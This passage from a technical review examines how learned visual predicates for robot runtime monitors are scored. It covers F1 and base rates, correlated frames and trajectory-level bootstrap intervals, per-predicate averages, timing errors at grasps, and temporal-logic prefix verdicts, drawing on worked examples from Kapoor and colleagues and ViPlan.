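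Under the same rule, a predicate that has learned nothing and assigns every frame the base rate of 4.8% as its probability gets its highest F1 by answering "true" everywhere. That F1 is only 0.09, but answering "false" everywhere gives 0.

Maximising F1 is also a poor choice when one kind of error is far worse than the other. Baygin and colleagues compare five threshold rules on 2,000 constructed test cases, with a base rate of 10% and a miss weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold with the best F1 on separate validation data detected 78% of positive cases and had the highest total weighted error of the five. A rule that required at least 95% recall on the validation data had 42% less weighted error, although its precision was only 0.35. Kapoor and colleagues also test a conformal threshold, which favours recall in this way.

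### Scores without a threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds at once by plotting recall against the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at each one. The area under the curve is the probability that a random true frame lies closer to the reference images than a random false frame. In the eight-frame example, this holds for 13 of the 16 true-false pairs, so the area is 0.81.

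A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Average precision summarises the curve by adding up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall from the previous threshold. For the eight frames, recall rises in four equal steps, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, which gives an average precision of 0.85.

The area under the ROC curve and average precision behave differently when a property is rare. Baygin and colleagues start with 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then repeat the negatives until positives make up 1% of the set. The area under the ROC curve stays at 0.866 because the share of negatives above any threshold is unchanged. Average precision falls from 0.884 to 0.354 because each threshold now produces 99 times as many false alarms. For a property like "the car is in the goal region", the precision–recall curve therefore better shows how often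 an alarm would be right.

A monitor will run a predicate with one fixed threshold, and neither curve evaluates that predicate. Suppose the distance is always below 0.3 when the car is at the goal and always above 0.4 elsewhere. The area under the ROC curve is then a perfect 1.00, but a predicate with a threshold of 0.1 could miss every visit. A curve is useful for choosing between encoders or distance functions, but the final test should report the confusion matrix at the chosen threshold.

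### Why 1,000 frames are not 1,000 independent tests

The simulated car travels 0.05 units between frames, and the goal region is 0.5 units wide. A straight drive through the middle therefore takes about ten frames, and the car can't turn tightly enough to circle inside the region. The 48 true frames in the reconstructed table might come from only five visits. Eight misses could then mean that the predicate turns true one or two frames late on every visit, a delay of at most a tenth of a second, or that it stays false for most of one visit, and the frame scores would be the same either way.

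Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a predicate that is wrong on one is likely to be wrong on the next. A standard formula estimates how much information remains. If n frames come from runs of m frames each, and the errors on any two frames of a run have correlation ρ, the frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 frames from ten runs, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces the effective number to 92. With no correlation it is 1,000, and with perfect correlation it is 10, one for each run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies the same reasoning to tests of language models, describes this range as a "sliding scale".

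Confidence intervals that ignore correlation between observations can be far too narrow. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated groups of 100 to 300 related observations and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true score. When all observations in a group were strongly and equally correlated, ordinary intervals often contained it only 20% to 40% of the time. When the correlation faded with distance, they contained it roughly 74% to 93% of the time. Video from a robot probably combines both patterns, because the resemblance between frames fades over time but the lighting and camera position can affect a whole run.

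Treating observations from the same person as independent can reverse a conclusion. Hong and colleagues also tested a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from the phone sensors of 25 people. Its measured F1, averaged over the activities, was 0.774, and they tested whether its true F1 exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. When they treated all observations as independent, the standard error was 0.004 and the evidence clearly showed that it did. The standard error rose to 0.020 when they grouped observations by person, and the evidence was no longer sufficient to conclude that the classifier beat the benchmark.

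Grouping matters less when groups are small. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) analyses 1,283 questions about 922 videos, an average of 1.39 per video, and its intervals barely change when it accounts for shared videos. A robot run can have hundreds of frames in one group, so accounting for grouping is more important there.

### Resampling whole trajectories

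A cluster bootstrap gives an interval that respects the grouping. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* sets out the procedure for repeated diagnostic tests on the same pigs, and *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) applies it to the trajectories of AI agents. For a learned predicate, the steps are:

1. Draw as many trajectories as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
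2. Keep all frames of each drawn trajectory, add up the four counts and compute the score.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores are the ends of the 95% interval.

Suppose the 1,000 frames come from ten runs of 100 frames each. The runs are invented, but their counts add up to those in the reconstructed table.

| Kind of run | Runs | TP per run | FN per run | FP per run | TN per run | F1 per run |
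|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, detected | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| Visit, missed | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| No visit, false alarm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| No visit, no alarm | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined |

A draw might contain four detected visits, the missed visit twice and four runs without a visit, which gives a recall of 32/48, or 0.67. Over all possible draws, the middle 95% of recall values is 0.50 to 1.00. An ordinary interval for 40 detections in 48 independent frames would be 0.70 to 0.91. For agreement, resampling gives an interval of 96.6% to 100%, while treating frames as independent gives 97.7% to 99.2%.

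The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If the predicate instead missed one or two frames on each of the six visits, every run with a visit would have a recall of 0.75 or 0.875. Recall in any draw would then fall between those values, and the interval would be narrower than the ordinary one.

Six visits are too few for a dependable interval. The upper end of 1.00 can't be the true recall, since the predicate has already missed a visit. Hong and colleagues warn that their method, which uses a formula instead of resampling, also becomes unreliable with few groups. Recording more runs helps much more than saving more frames per second. Kapoor and colleagues report no intervals for the car's frame scores.

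An evaluator comparing two predicates should score both on the same drawn trajectories and record the difference for each draw. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about aerial videos, recomputes such differences within every draw. Subtracting the endpoints of two separate intervals would ignore that both predicates were scored on the same easy and difficult runs.

Some evaluations omit runs in which the event never occurs. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) omits them because they carry no information about its measure, the share of events on which each forecasting method wins. Omitting these runs doesn't affect recall either, but it can raise precision. In the ten-run example, dropping the four runs without a visit would remove all six false positives and raise precision from 0.87 to 1.00.

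### Pooled and per-trajectory averages

Adding up the counts of all ten runs before computing F1 gives the pooled value, 0.85. Computing F1 for each run and averaging the results gives something else, and the answer depends on the three runs in which F1 is 0/0:

- Leaving them out gives 5/7, or 0.71.
- Counting them as 0 gives 0.50.
- Counting them as 1 gives 0.80.
- Using only the six runs with a visit gives 0.83.

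Software may assign a value to an undefined metric without the user noticing. Baygin and colleagues show that one common library returns 0, 1 or "not a number" for an undefined precision, depending on a single setting. An evaluation that averages over runs should therefore state its rule for undefined values.

Agreement here is 98.6% whether it is averaged across runs or pooled, because all runs are equally long. When lengths differ, the two results can differ. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one group of 10 cases and another of 90, where the average is higher than the pooled value for agreement (85.0% versus 81.0%) but lower for F1 (73.3% versus 79.6%).

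A pooled score describes performance on a randomly chosen frame, while an average over runs describes performance on a randomly chosen run. If each run is a separate robot delivery, the robot's owner may care more about the average. But F1 for a single run can be very unstable when the run is short, such as one with eight frames. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) cites experiments by Forman and Scholz in which averaging F1 over separate portions of the data made results look worse than they were. It is safest to report pooled F1 with an interval computed by resampling whole trajectories, alongside the scores for individual runs.

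When a system has many predicates, evaluators must also choose how to combine their scores. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) computes scores for each robot predicate separately and then averages them, so that frequent predicates don't dominate. In one comparison, its model has an average F1 of 0.94 but an average accuracy of only 90%. For a single predicate, F1 exceeds accuracy only when true positives outnumber true negatives. At least one of these predicates must therefore have more true positives than true negatives, unlike "the car is in the goal region", which has 40 true positives and 946 true negatives.

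## Why can a predicate with high overall accuracy still be wrong?

The simulated car is in the goal region in only 48 of the 1,000 frames. A predicate that always outputs "false" is right on the other 952, so its overall accuracy, or agreement, is 95.2% even though it doesn't use the camera. The learned predicate's 98.6% is therefore less impressive than it looks, but it is still an improvement, with 14 errors instead of 48.

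### Recovering the base rate

Papers often leave out the base rate, which a reader needs to work out what a constant predicate would score. The formula that recovered it for the car from precision p, recall r and agreement A comes from counting the errors. If b is the base rate:

- True positives make up rb of all frames, and misses make up (1 − r)b.
- The predicate outputs "true" on rb/p of all frames, because a share p of those outputs is right.
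- False alarms are the rest of the "true" outputs, rb/p − rb.

Misses and false alarms together account for all disagreement, so

1 − A = b(1 + r/p − 2r), and therefore b = (1 − A) / (1 + r/p − 2r)

The predicate for the car's obstacle zone has precision 0.69, recall 0.94 and agreement 96.5%, which gives a base rate of 0.035/(1 + 1.362 − 1.88) = 0.035/0.482, or 7.3% (7.0% to 7.6%, allowing for rounding). Always answering "false" would therefore match 92.7% of the labels. The learned predicate only halves the errors of that fixed answer, from about 73 to 35 per 1,000 frames.

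Kapoor and colleagues also scored both predicates at a second threshold, which lets us check the base rates. The labels don't depend on the threshold, so the base rates should come out the same. They differ by only 0.1 percentage points, going from 4.8% to 4.7% for the goal and from 7.3% to 7.4% for the obstacle zone.

The base-rate formula works only if all three scores come from the same confusion matrix. A quick test is whether the published F1 equals 2pr/(p + r), as it does for the car. For the "hold" predicate on the real robot, precision 0.721 and recall 0.750 imply an F1 of 0.735, but the paper reports 0.666, probably because the scores were averaged over runs. The formula's 55% base rate for "hold" is therefore only a rough estimate. The formula also becomes unreliable when precision and recall are both close to 1, because it divides one tiny number by another.

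### When the property is usually true

F1 makes constant predicates easy to detect in the car experiment, where "always false" scores 0 and "always true" scores only 0.09. It is much less useful for this when a property is common. "Always true" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b), which approaches 1 as b approaches 1.

Kapoor and colleagues' results on MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, appear to be such a case. For "grasp", precision is 0.971, recall is 0.999 and agreement is 97.3%. For "place", precision is 0.901, recall is 1.000 and agreement is 91.4%. The table compares both predicates with the car's. "Errors avoided" is the share of the better constant's errors that the learned predicate doesn't make.

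| Predicate | Base rate | Agreement | Agreement of the better constant | Errors avoided | F1 | F1 of "always true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in goal region | 4.8% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 71% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Car in obstacle zone | 7.3% | 96.5% | 92.7% | 52% | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Arm: grasp | 88% | 97.3% | 88% | 78% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Arm: place | 78% | 91.4% | 78% | 60% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

"Place" has the lowest agreement of the four predicates, but it improves on its constant baseline by more than the obstacle predicate does. However, its F1 of 0.95 makes it look better than it is. Its recall of 1.000 means that practically all its errors are false alarms, about 86 per 1,000 frames. Only about 217 frames per 1,000 show an object that is not yet in place, so the predicate is wrong on 40% of them. A robot that stopped work as soon as "place" became true would often stop too early.

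These base rates depend on the assumption that the numbers printed for each MetaWorld predicate are precision, recall and agreement, in that order. The rates are surprisingly high. If "grasp" is true on 88% of frames and "place" on 78%, both are true on at least 66%, although placing should come after grasping. That would make sense if each label stays true once the arm has reached the subgoal. Anyone relying on the figures should check this in the paper's code. Because the printed numbers are rounded, the base rate for "grasp" could also be anywhere between 83% and 92%.

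The problem can occur even at a moderate base rate. If "hold" is true on 55% of the real robot's frames, a predicate that always returns true has an F1 of 0.71, only slightly below the 0.735 calculated from the learned predicate's precision and recall.

### Averages over several predicates

Systems usually need many predicates, and their average accuracy can be high even when one of them is useless. ViPlan, a household and block-stacking benchmark by Merler and colleagues, shows this by reporting accuracy for each predicate separately. Each of its two simulated worlds has 75 tasks across three levels of difficulty. At the start of a task, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question for every possible combination of predicate and objects, and a symbolic planner makes a plan from the answers. In the household world, the simulator fills in whatever the camera can't see. When a later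 answer contradicts the plan, the model answers the full set of questions again and the planner makes a new plan.

In the block world, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. These are some accuracies on the medium tasks, where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering:

| Model | Clear | In column | Left of | On | Right of | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
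| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The larger LLaVA model has a mean accuracy of 0.88, but on "clear" it does about as well as chance. This error is especially serious because the robot can only move clear blocks, so the planner needs this predicate for every move.

Pooling all the answers instead of averaging over predicates would hide the problem even more. With six blocks, there are 30 possible "on" questions (is the red block on the blue one, is the blue one on the red one, and so on) but only six "clear" questions. At most five of the 30 "on" statements can be true, since the bottom block of a stack rests on the table, so answering "false" to all of them would be right at least 83% of the time. If the blocks stand in three stacks of two, half of them are clear, so giving the same answer to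 every "clear" question would be right only 50% of the time.

Most models were less accurate on the household tasks. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the benchmark, averaged 78% on the hard tasks. It was right 98% of the time on "holding" and 94% on "on top", but only 63% on "reachable" and 53% on "open". Newer models may do much better, but their averages could hide the same kind of gap between predicates.

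A stable average can also hide large changes on individual predicates. On the simple household tasks, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had a mean accuracy of 71% both with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy on "reachable" rose from 35% to 54%, while "next to" fell from 79% to 65%. Some of this may be because two runs of the benchmark rarely test exactly the same images. A model's answers influence which plan the robot follows, and therefore which scenes the model has to judge next.

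ViPlan doesn't report base rates with these accuracies, so the low ones are hard to interpret. An accuracy of 53% on "open" looks like guessing, but if 80% of the doors and drawers in the questions were closed, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time.

An average over tasks can also hide poor performance on one of them. Kapoor and colleagues report that their method had the highest mean F1 of the methods compared, 0.817, across three simulated manipulation environments. It scored 0.961 and 0.897 in two of them but 0.593 in the third, where the robot sorts blocks by colour.

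One study compared embedding predicates with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, on five recordings of a real robot. Each recording had two to four phases, with one predicate per phase. If phases don't overlap, the base rates of k phases add up to at most 100%, so they average at most 1/k. Predicates that are always false would therefore have a mean agreement of at least 50% with two phases, 67% with three and 75% with four. Over the five recordings, this comes to at least 62%, which is more than the 57% that Qwen2-VL-2B achieved. The embedding predicates achieved 94%. On the four-phase recording, they also had higher agreement than Qwen2-VL-2B (86% against 81%) and got the order of the phases right, which Qwen2-VL-2B did not. But their F1 on that recording was lower (0.53 against 0.59), which their mean F1 of 0.81 doesn't show.

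### From correct answers to completed plans

A plan can fail even when accuracy is high on every predicate. On ViPlan's hard block tasks, InternVL3 78B answered between 95% and 100% of the questions correctly for each predicate, and Gemma-3 27B answered between 84% and 100% correctly. Merler and colleagues selected these two and three other models from 21 for their main experiments. With the same prompts, the five models solved an average of 19% of the hard tasks. An episode can require 120 answers, and even at 99% accuracy, all of them would be right only 30% of the time if errors were independent.

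But planning success also misses some errors, so it can't simply replace accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper, their system for inventing predicates, in a simulated kitchen with 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 that no sequence of actions can solve. A method gets credit for an impossible problem if it returns no plan.

| Source of the predicates | Easy solved | Hard solved | Impossible recognised |
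|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Written by a human expert, with the actions' rules | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Built into the simulator, with true values | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Invented after random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The simulator's own predicates had no classification errors, yet planning with them solved only 22% of the hard problems. The system still had to learn from experience what each action requires and changes, and perfectly accurate predicates may be a poor basis for learning that. A low planning score therefore does not prove that the predicates are inaccurate. The last row has the same flaw as the accuracy of a predicate that always returns false for a rare property, because a planner that almost never finds a plan gets a perfect score on impossible problems.

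On a real robot arm, the planner recognised only 47% of the impossible problems when it used the expert's predicates and rules. If the rules were correct and the model had judged every image correctly, the planner should have found no plan for any of them. Misjudged images are a likely cause, but we can't confirm this from the planning score alone.

A few wrong predicate values can cause SkillWrapper to learn the wrong preconditions. It groups a skill's successful executions by which predicates changed, then keeps as preconditions only the predicates that were true before every execution in the group. Suppose the robot must hold a teapot in order to pour. If the model wrongly labels "holding" false before one pour but correctly labels it true afterwards, the predicate appears to have changed. That execution falls into a small separate group, which the system discards as noise. If the model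 wrongly labels "holding" false both before and after, nothing appears to have changed, and the execution joins the main group. Because "holding" is now false before one execution in that group, the system drops it as a precondition and may later plan to pour without picking up the teapot. The consistent error does more harm here than the erratic one, even though it adds only two wrong values to the accuracy calculation.

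One way to make planning less fragile is to stop treating each predicate's predicted value as certain. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) extracts a probability for each predicate instead of a true or false value, so the planner can allow for several possible states. The method calculates each state's probability by assuming that the predicates are independent apart from known constraints, such as two predicates that can't both be true. If the predicates are related in other ways, the planner may have to consider too many states and become overly cautious.

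### Errors at the moment of the grasp

Accuracy averaged over time weights every frame equally, but a robot's software may use the predicate's value at only a few moments. In an invented example, a camera records 20 frames per second for ten seconds. The arm grasps a block at frame 80 and releases it at frame 140, and the "holding" predicate becomes true five frames late.

| Frames | Number of frames | Label | Predicate | Correct |
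|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 80 | false | false | 80 |
| 80–84 | 5 | true | false | 0 |
| 85–139 | 55 | true | true | 55 |
| 140–199 | 60 | false | false | 60 |

Agreement is 97.5%, precision is 1.00, recall is 0.92 and F1 is 0.96. The base rate is 30% and balanced accuracy is also 0.96, so the constant-predicate problem does not explain the high agreement. But for the first quarter of a second after the robot closes its fingers on the block, the predicate is always wrong about whether the robot is holding it. If the robot checks the predicate then, it may open its hand and try again even though it already has the block.

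A second predicate might instead miss five separate frames in the middle of the carry. It would have the same confusion matrix but would pass the check after the grasp every time. Measuring agreement by distance from the nearest label change would distinguish the two predicates, which no measure computed from the four counts can do. The late predicate is right on 50% of the ten frames around the grasp (75 to 84), the same as a constant prediction, and on 100% of all other frames.

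Overall agreement also depends on how much uneventful video surrounds the grasp. A delay lowers agreement by the length of the delay divided by the length of the recording, here 0.25 seconds out of 10. If the recording lasted a minute, with the arm idle for the extra 50 seconds, agreement would rise to 99.6%, even though the delay at every grasp would be the same. A higher frame rate wouldn't change the percentage, because the number of wrong frames would grow in proportion to the total.

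Kapoor and colleagues describe a plausible cause of such errors. When two states have similar embeddings, the predicate can switch too early or too late near the boundary between them. They call this rare in their manipulation tasks, but they support this with example plots rather than a count of errors near transitions. ViPlan can't show how common these errors are either, because its household simulator jumps straight to the state after each action, so the model never has to judge a half-closed hand.

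Some apparent errors near a transition come from imprecise labels. If two people disagree by two frames about when a grasp begins, a predicate that is two frames late may not be wrong. But leaving the frames near transitions out of the score would remove all five errors in the example and give the late predicate 100% accuracy. Reporting those frames separately, along with the typical delay in frames, keeps the errors visible.

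### When accuracy is enough

Overall accuracy counts errors correctly, which is sometimes all an evaluator needs. If every error does the same harm c, the expected harm per frame is c(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy, so the predicate with higher accuracy is better at any base rate. A skewed base rate makes the percentage look impressive, but it doesn't change the ranking of two predicates tested on the same frames.

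If the property is true about half the time, the percentage is easy to interpret because a constant scores only about 50%. The real robot's "hold" predicate is close to this case. Its agreement is 70%, compared with roughly 55% for "always true". By that measure it looks mediocre, which is a fairer impression than its F1 gives.

The condition that all errors be equally harmful is harder to meet. At the first threshold, the car's goal predicate has about 8 misses and 6 false alarms per 1,000 frames. At the second, its precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.93 imply about 3 misses and 12 false alarms. Agreement is slightly higher at the first threshold (98.6% against 98.5%). But if a miss is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm, the second threshold is better. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the second threshold does about half the total harm (42 against 86, counting each false alarm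 as 1). The harm can also depend on when the error occurs. Detecting "holding" late at the grasp matters more than missing a frame halfway to the box.

### Breakdowns that expose the errors

An evaluator who has the labels and the predicate's outputs can calculate all of these without collecting more data:

| Possible problem | What to report |
|---|---|
| A constant would score nearly as well | Base rate, and the agreement and F1 of "always true" and "always false" |
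| The predicate fails on the rarer answer | Error rates on truly positive and truly negative frames, separately |
| One predicate is much weaker than the rest | All four counts for each predicate, with the worst one named next to the average |
| Errors gather around events | Agreement by distance from the nearest label change, and the delay at each change |
| Answers are wrong when the software uses them | Agreement on only those frames where a planner or monitor reads the predicate |

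A vision-language model needs a stricter baseline than a constant answer, because it can guess from the question alone. Asked whether a refrigerator is open, it can answer "no" without looking and will usually be right. Merler and colleagues gave InternVL3.5 38B blank images in a setup where the model chose the robot's actions directly. Its success fell from 16% to 4% on the block tasks but stayed at 24% on the household tasks. The same test would work for predicates. If a model's accuracy on "open" is just as high with a blank image, its answers give the planner no information about the refrigerator in front of the robot.

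## How is agreement measured across whole trajectories?

Monitor users often want one verdict per run, such as whether the robot ever reached its goal. Evaluators can compare that verdict with ground truth in several ways, and the same run can score well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose a robot runs for 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99. It reaches its goal at step 60 and stays there. The learned predicate "at the goal" is right at every step except step 5, where it is wrongly true. The specification is "eventually at the goal".

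| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timestep agreement | Predicate and label at each step | 99 of 100 match |
| Final-verdict agreement | Verdicts on the complete run | Match (both true) |
| Prefix-verdict agreement | Verdicts on the run so far, after each step | 45 of 100 match |
| Event matching | Detected and real arrivals, within a time tolerance | One match, one false alarm |
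| Detection delay | Step of first detection minus step of arrival | −55 steps |

The ground-truth verdict becomes true at step 60. The learned verdict becomes true at step 5 and stays true, because "eventually" needs only one true step. Although the final verdict is right, the two disagree from step 5 to step 59, so one wrong frame causes 55 wrong prefix verdicts.

With "always avoid the obstacle", the same error also makes the final verdict wrong. Suppose the robot stays clear of the obstacle for all 100 steps, but the predicate "at the obstacle" is wrongly true at step 5. The learned verdict becomes false at that step and stays false, so all 95 prefix verdicts from step 5 onwards are wrong, including the last.

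The verdict on a plain "eventually" or "always" changes at most once. If the learned verdict changes at step t̂, the true one at step t, and the run has n steps, then

prefix-verdict agreement = 1 − |t̂ − t| / n

where a verdict that never changes counts as changing at step n. This gives 45% for the first run and 5% for the second. For these two operators, prefix agreement is therefore a measure of timing relative to the length of the run. A ten-step delay costs ten percentage points in a run of 100 steps but only one in a run of 1,000.

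### Verdicts that later steps can still change

A robot that has not reached its goal by step 30 might still reach it later. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore gives each prefix of a trajectory one of three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the specification, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Later steps cannot change a "true" or "false" verdict, so one early error can affect the verdict for the rest of the run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) also recommends treating a monitor's observations as the beginning of a longer behaviour, not a completed one.

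Scoring with only two verdicts, "true" and "false", can hide a missed violation. Suppose the specification is "holding until in the box", and the gripper drops the block for good at step 30. The learned "holding" predicate wrongly stays true to the end, while "in the box" is correctly false throughout. With two verdicts, the true and learned verdicts are both "false" at every step, so prefix agreement is 100%. With a third verdict, "inconclusive", the true verdict is "false" from step 30 while the learned one remains "inconclusive", which gives 70 wrong prefix verdicts.

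Kapoor and colleagues treat every −1 from their two-valued monitor as an alert. For "eventually at the goal", the monitor would therefore raise an alert at every step until the robot arrives.

### Sequence results for the car and the robot arms

Ordering agreement is the share of runs in which the predicates give the right answer about the order of events. Kapoor and colleagues report it for four sets of test runs:

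| Test | Sequence | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Goal A, then goal B | about 60 | 100% |
| MetaWorld, simulated arm | Grasp, then place | 24 | 24 |
| DROID, real arm, several phases | Two to four phases in order | 5 | 4 |
| DROID, real arm, one grasp | Hold, then release | 15 | 15 |

For the car, precision and recall are also 1.00, so at least one run must have satisfied "A, then B". The paper doesn't report how many runs violated it, and the base-rate formula can't recover the number because it becomes 0/0 when scores are perfect. For "reach A" and "avoid C", the results table has only frame scores. The trajectory verdict on "always avoid C" would have been worth reporting, since the obstacle predicate produces many false alarms.

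The MetaWorld result shows that predicates can turn true in the correct order even when their timing is wrong. The "place" predicate has many false positives before the object is in place, but the order was still correct in all 24 runs, presumably because "grasp" turned true earlier still.

In the comparison with Qwen2-VL-2B on the five multi-phase recordings, that model received an image from each phase and a description of the desired behaviour. The results for each recording were:

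| Recording | Phases | Embedding predicates: agreement | Order | Qwen2-VL-2B: agreement | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, then paper | 2 | 97.7% | right | 38.3% | right |
| Tap, then spoon | 2 | 93.7% | wrong | 70.0% | right |
| Chain of four actions | 4 | 86.2% | right | 81.1% | wrong |
| White cloth, then blue cloth | 3 | 95.9% | right | 25.8% | wrong |
| Bottles, then stove | 3 | 96.6% | right | 68.5% | wrong |

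Timestep agreement does not reliably indicate whether the order is right. Qwen2-VL-2B got the order right in a recording where it matched only 38% of the labels, while the embedding predicates got it wrong in one where they matched 94%. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the wrong order to the similar embeddings of that recording's phases.

The embedding predicates' successes on the three longer recordings are hard to attribute to luck, since random guessing would get all three orders right about once in 864 attempts. Qwen2-VL-2B succeeded only on the two-phase recordings, where a guess is right half the time. Still, five recordings are very weak evidence that one method is better than the other. The embedding predicates won on three and lost on one, and four fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly in 10 of 16 cases.

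Because Qwen2-VL-2B is small and old, its scores are also weak evidence of what current vision-language models can do. More recent tests suggest that such models no longer struggle with order. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on successful robot runs and measured how well its estimates of progress followed the order of the frames. The model scored 98.9 out of 100 on familiar kinds of data and 99.7 on unfamiliar ones.

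### A "release" predicate that is true on nearly every frame

The perfect score on the 15 single-grasp recordings needs a closer look, because one of its two predicates barely works:

| Predicate | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Ordering agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.721 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 1.000 (both together) |
| Release | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.163 | 1.000 (both together) |

The scores for "release" reveal how often it is true. With a recall of 1 there are no misses, so every disagreement is a false alarm. If the predicate is true on a share f of the frames, it follows that

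agreement − precision = (1 − f)(1 − precision)

The left side is 0.001, so 1 − f is about 0.001/0.838, or 0.1%, which means the predicate is true on about 99.9% of frames. The equation holds for each run separately, so the estimate hardly depends on whether the researchers pooled the frames or averaged over runs.

The specification requires "hold" at some step and "release" at a later one. Because "release" is almost always true, the monitor outputs "yes" soon after "hold" is first true. Kapoor and colleagues selected only recordings that contained a valid grasp followed by a release. They used 10 for calibration and 15 for testing. The correct output was therefore "yes" for all 15 test recordings, and a monitor that always output "yes" would also have scored 100%.

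The paper acknowledges the low precision of "release" but says that the monitor identified the order correctly in every episode. The score does not support that claim, because the test contained no run in which the order could have been wrong. The reference labels rule out such a run by requiring a "hold" before any "release", so a run can violate the sequence only if the arm never grasps or never lets go.

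Ordering agreement would probably have been near zero if it had been defined by the first frame on which each predicate is true, because "release" is true from the start of almost every run and would usually come first. The reported 1.000 makes sense only if the score measures whether *some* "hold" precedes *some* "release". Papers should therefore state which rule they use.

Checking the verdict on every prefix would have exposed the problem without new recordings. While the arm is still carrying the object, the correct verdict on "hold, then release" is "not yet", but the learned verdict is already "yes". The "hold" label is true on roughly 55% of frames, so about half of the prefix verdicts would probably be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues' definition of semantic correctness requires a match on every prefix, but their sequence scores include only one verdict per run.

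### Runs that violate the specification

Trajectory agreement has the same base-rate problem as timestep agreement. If a share s of the test runs satisfies the specification, a monitor that accepts every run has a trajectory agreement of s. To detect such a monitor, a test needs violating runs, and it should report both the share of satisfying runs that the monitor accepts and the share of violating runs that it rejects.

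Some violating runs are easy to make. Cutting each of the 15 recordings just before the gripper opens would produce 15 runs with a grasp and no release. The monitor would almost certainly accept nearly all of them, which would lower its agreement over the 30 runs to about 50%. Playing a recording backwards produces a violating run for "goal A, then goal B", but not here, because a reversed grasp and release still shows an open hand, then a closed one, then an open one.

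*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues, however, that altered recordings of successful runs can't represent the failures that occur when a robot reacts to its own mistakes. The paper examined three models that score robot behaviour from video, one of which had learned from such altered recordings. All three gave high scores to a run in which a robot lifted a lid towards the table and knocked it into a bowl that it had been told not to hit. According to the paper, real failures are rare in public data because they are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and because researchers who want demonstrations of good behaviour often filter them out.

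When an evaluation includes failed runs, a model that scores very well on successful runs often can't detect the failures. Leng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the order of frames, and also had it label each half-second of 40 recordings of two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or failed. It recognised none of the failed steps. Their own model, Flora, recognised 53% of them, but also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. *Robometer* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model. In a failure-detection test, it accepted every successful run, so it would have scored 100% on a test set of successes alone, but it caught very few of the failures.

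The measure on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, value-order correlation, is the rank correlation between a model's estimates of progress and the time of each frame in successful runs. A model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore also plays each run forwards and then backwards, and gives high scores to estimates that rise in the first half and fall in the second. Such a model would score +1 on the first half and −1 on the second, for an average of 0.

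The test set of Liu and colleagues also contains groups of runs that begin with the same kind of mistake. In one run the robot carries on without correcting the mistake, in another it corrects it, and in a third it tries to and fails. A model gets credit for a run only if its estimates move in the right direction at every stage. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 for tracking progress over time but 12.8 for failure and recovery, where no model tested without examples of the tasks scored above 15.6. (The maximum is 100, and some models scored below zero.) Such groups would also be a good test for temporal specifications, because the satisfying and violating runs look alike until the moment that decides whether the specification is met.

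### How much a perfect score proves

Even a good mixture of runs leaves uncertainty when there are few of them. If a monitor is right on each run with probability p, it gets n independent runs right with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Perfect result | Lower bound on p | Error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 0.82 | 18% |
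| 24 of 24 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 60 of 60 | 0.95 | 5% |

As a quick estimate, a perfect score on n cases can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. A single mistake makes the lower bound on accuracy much lower, and with 4 of 5 cases correct it is 0.34.

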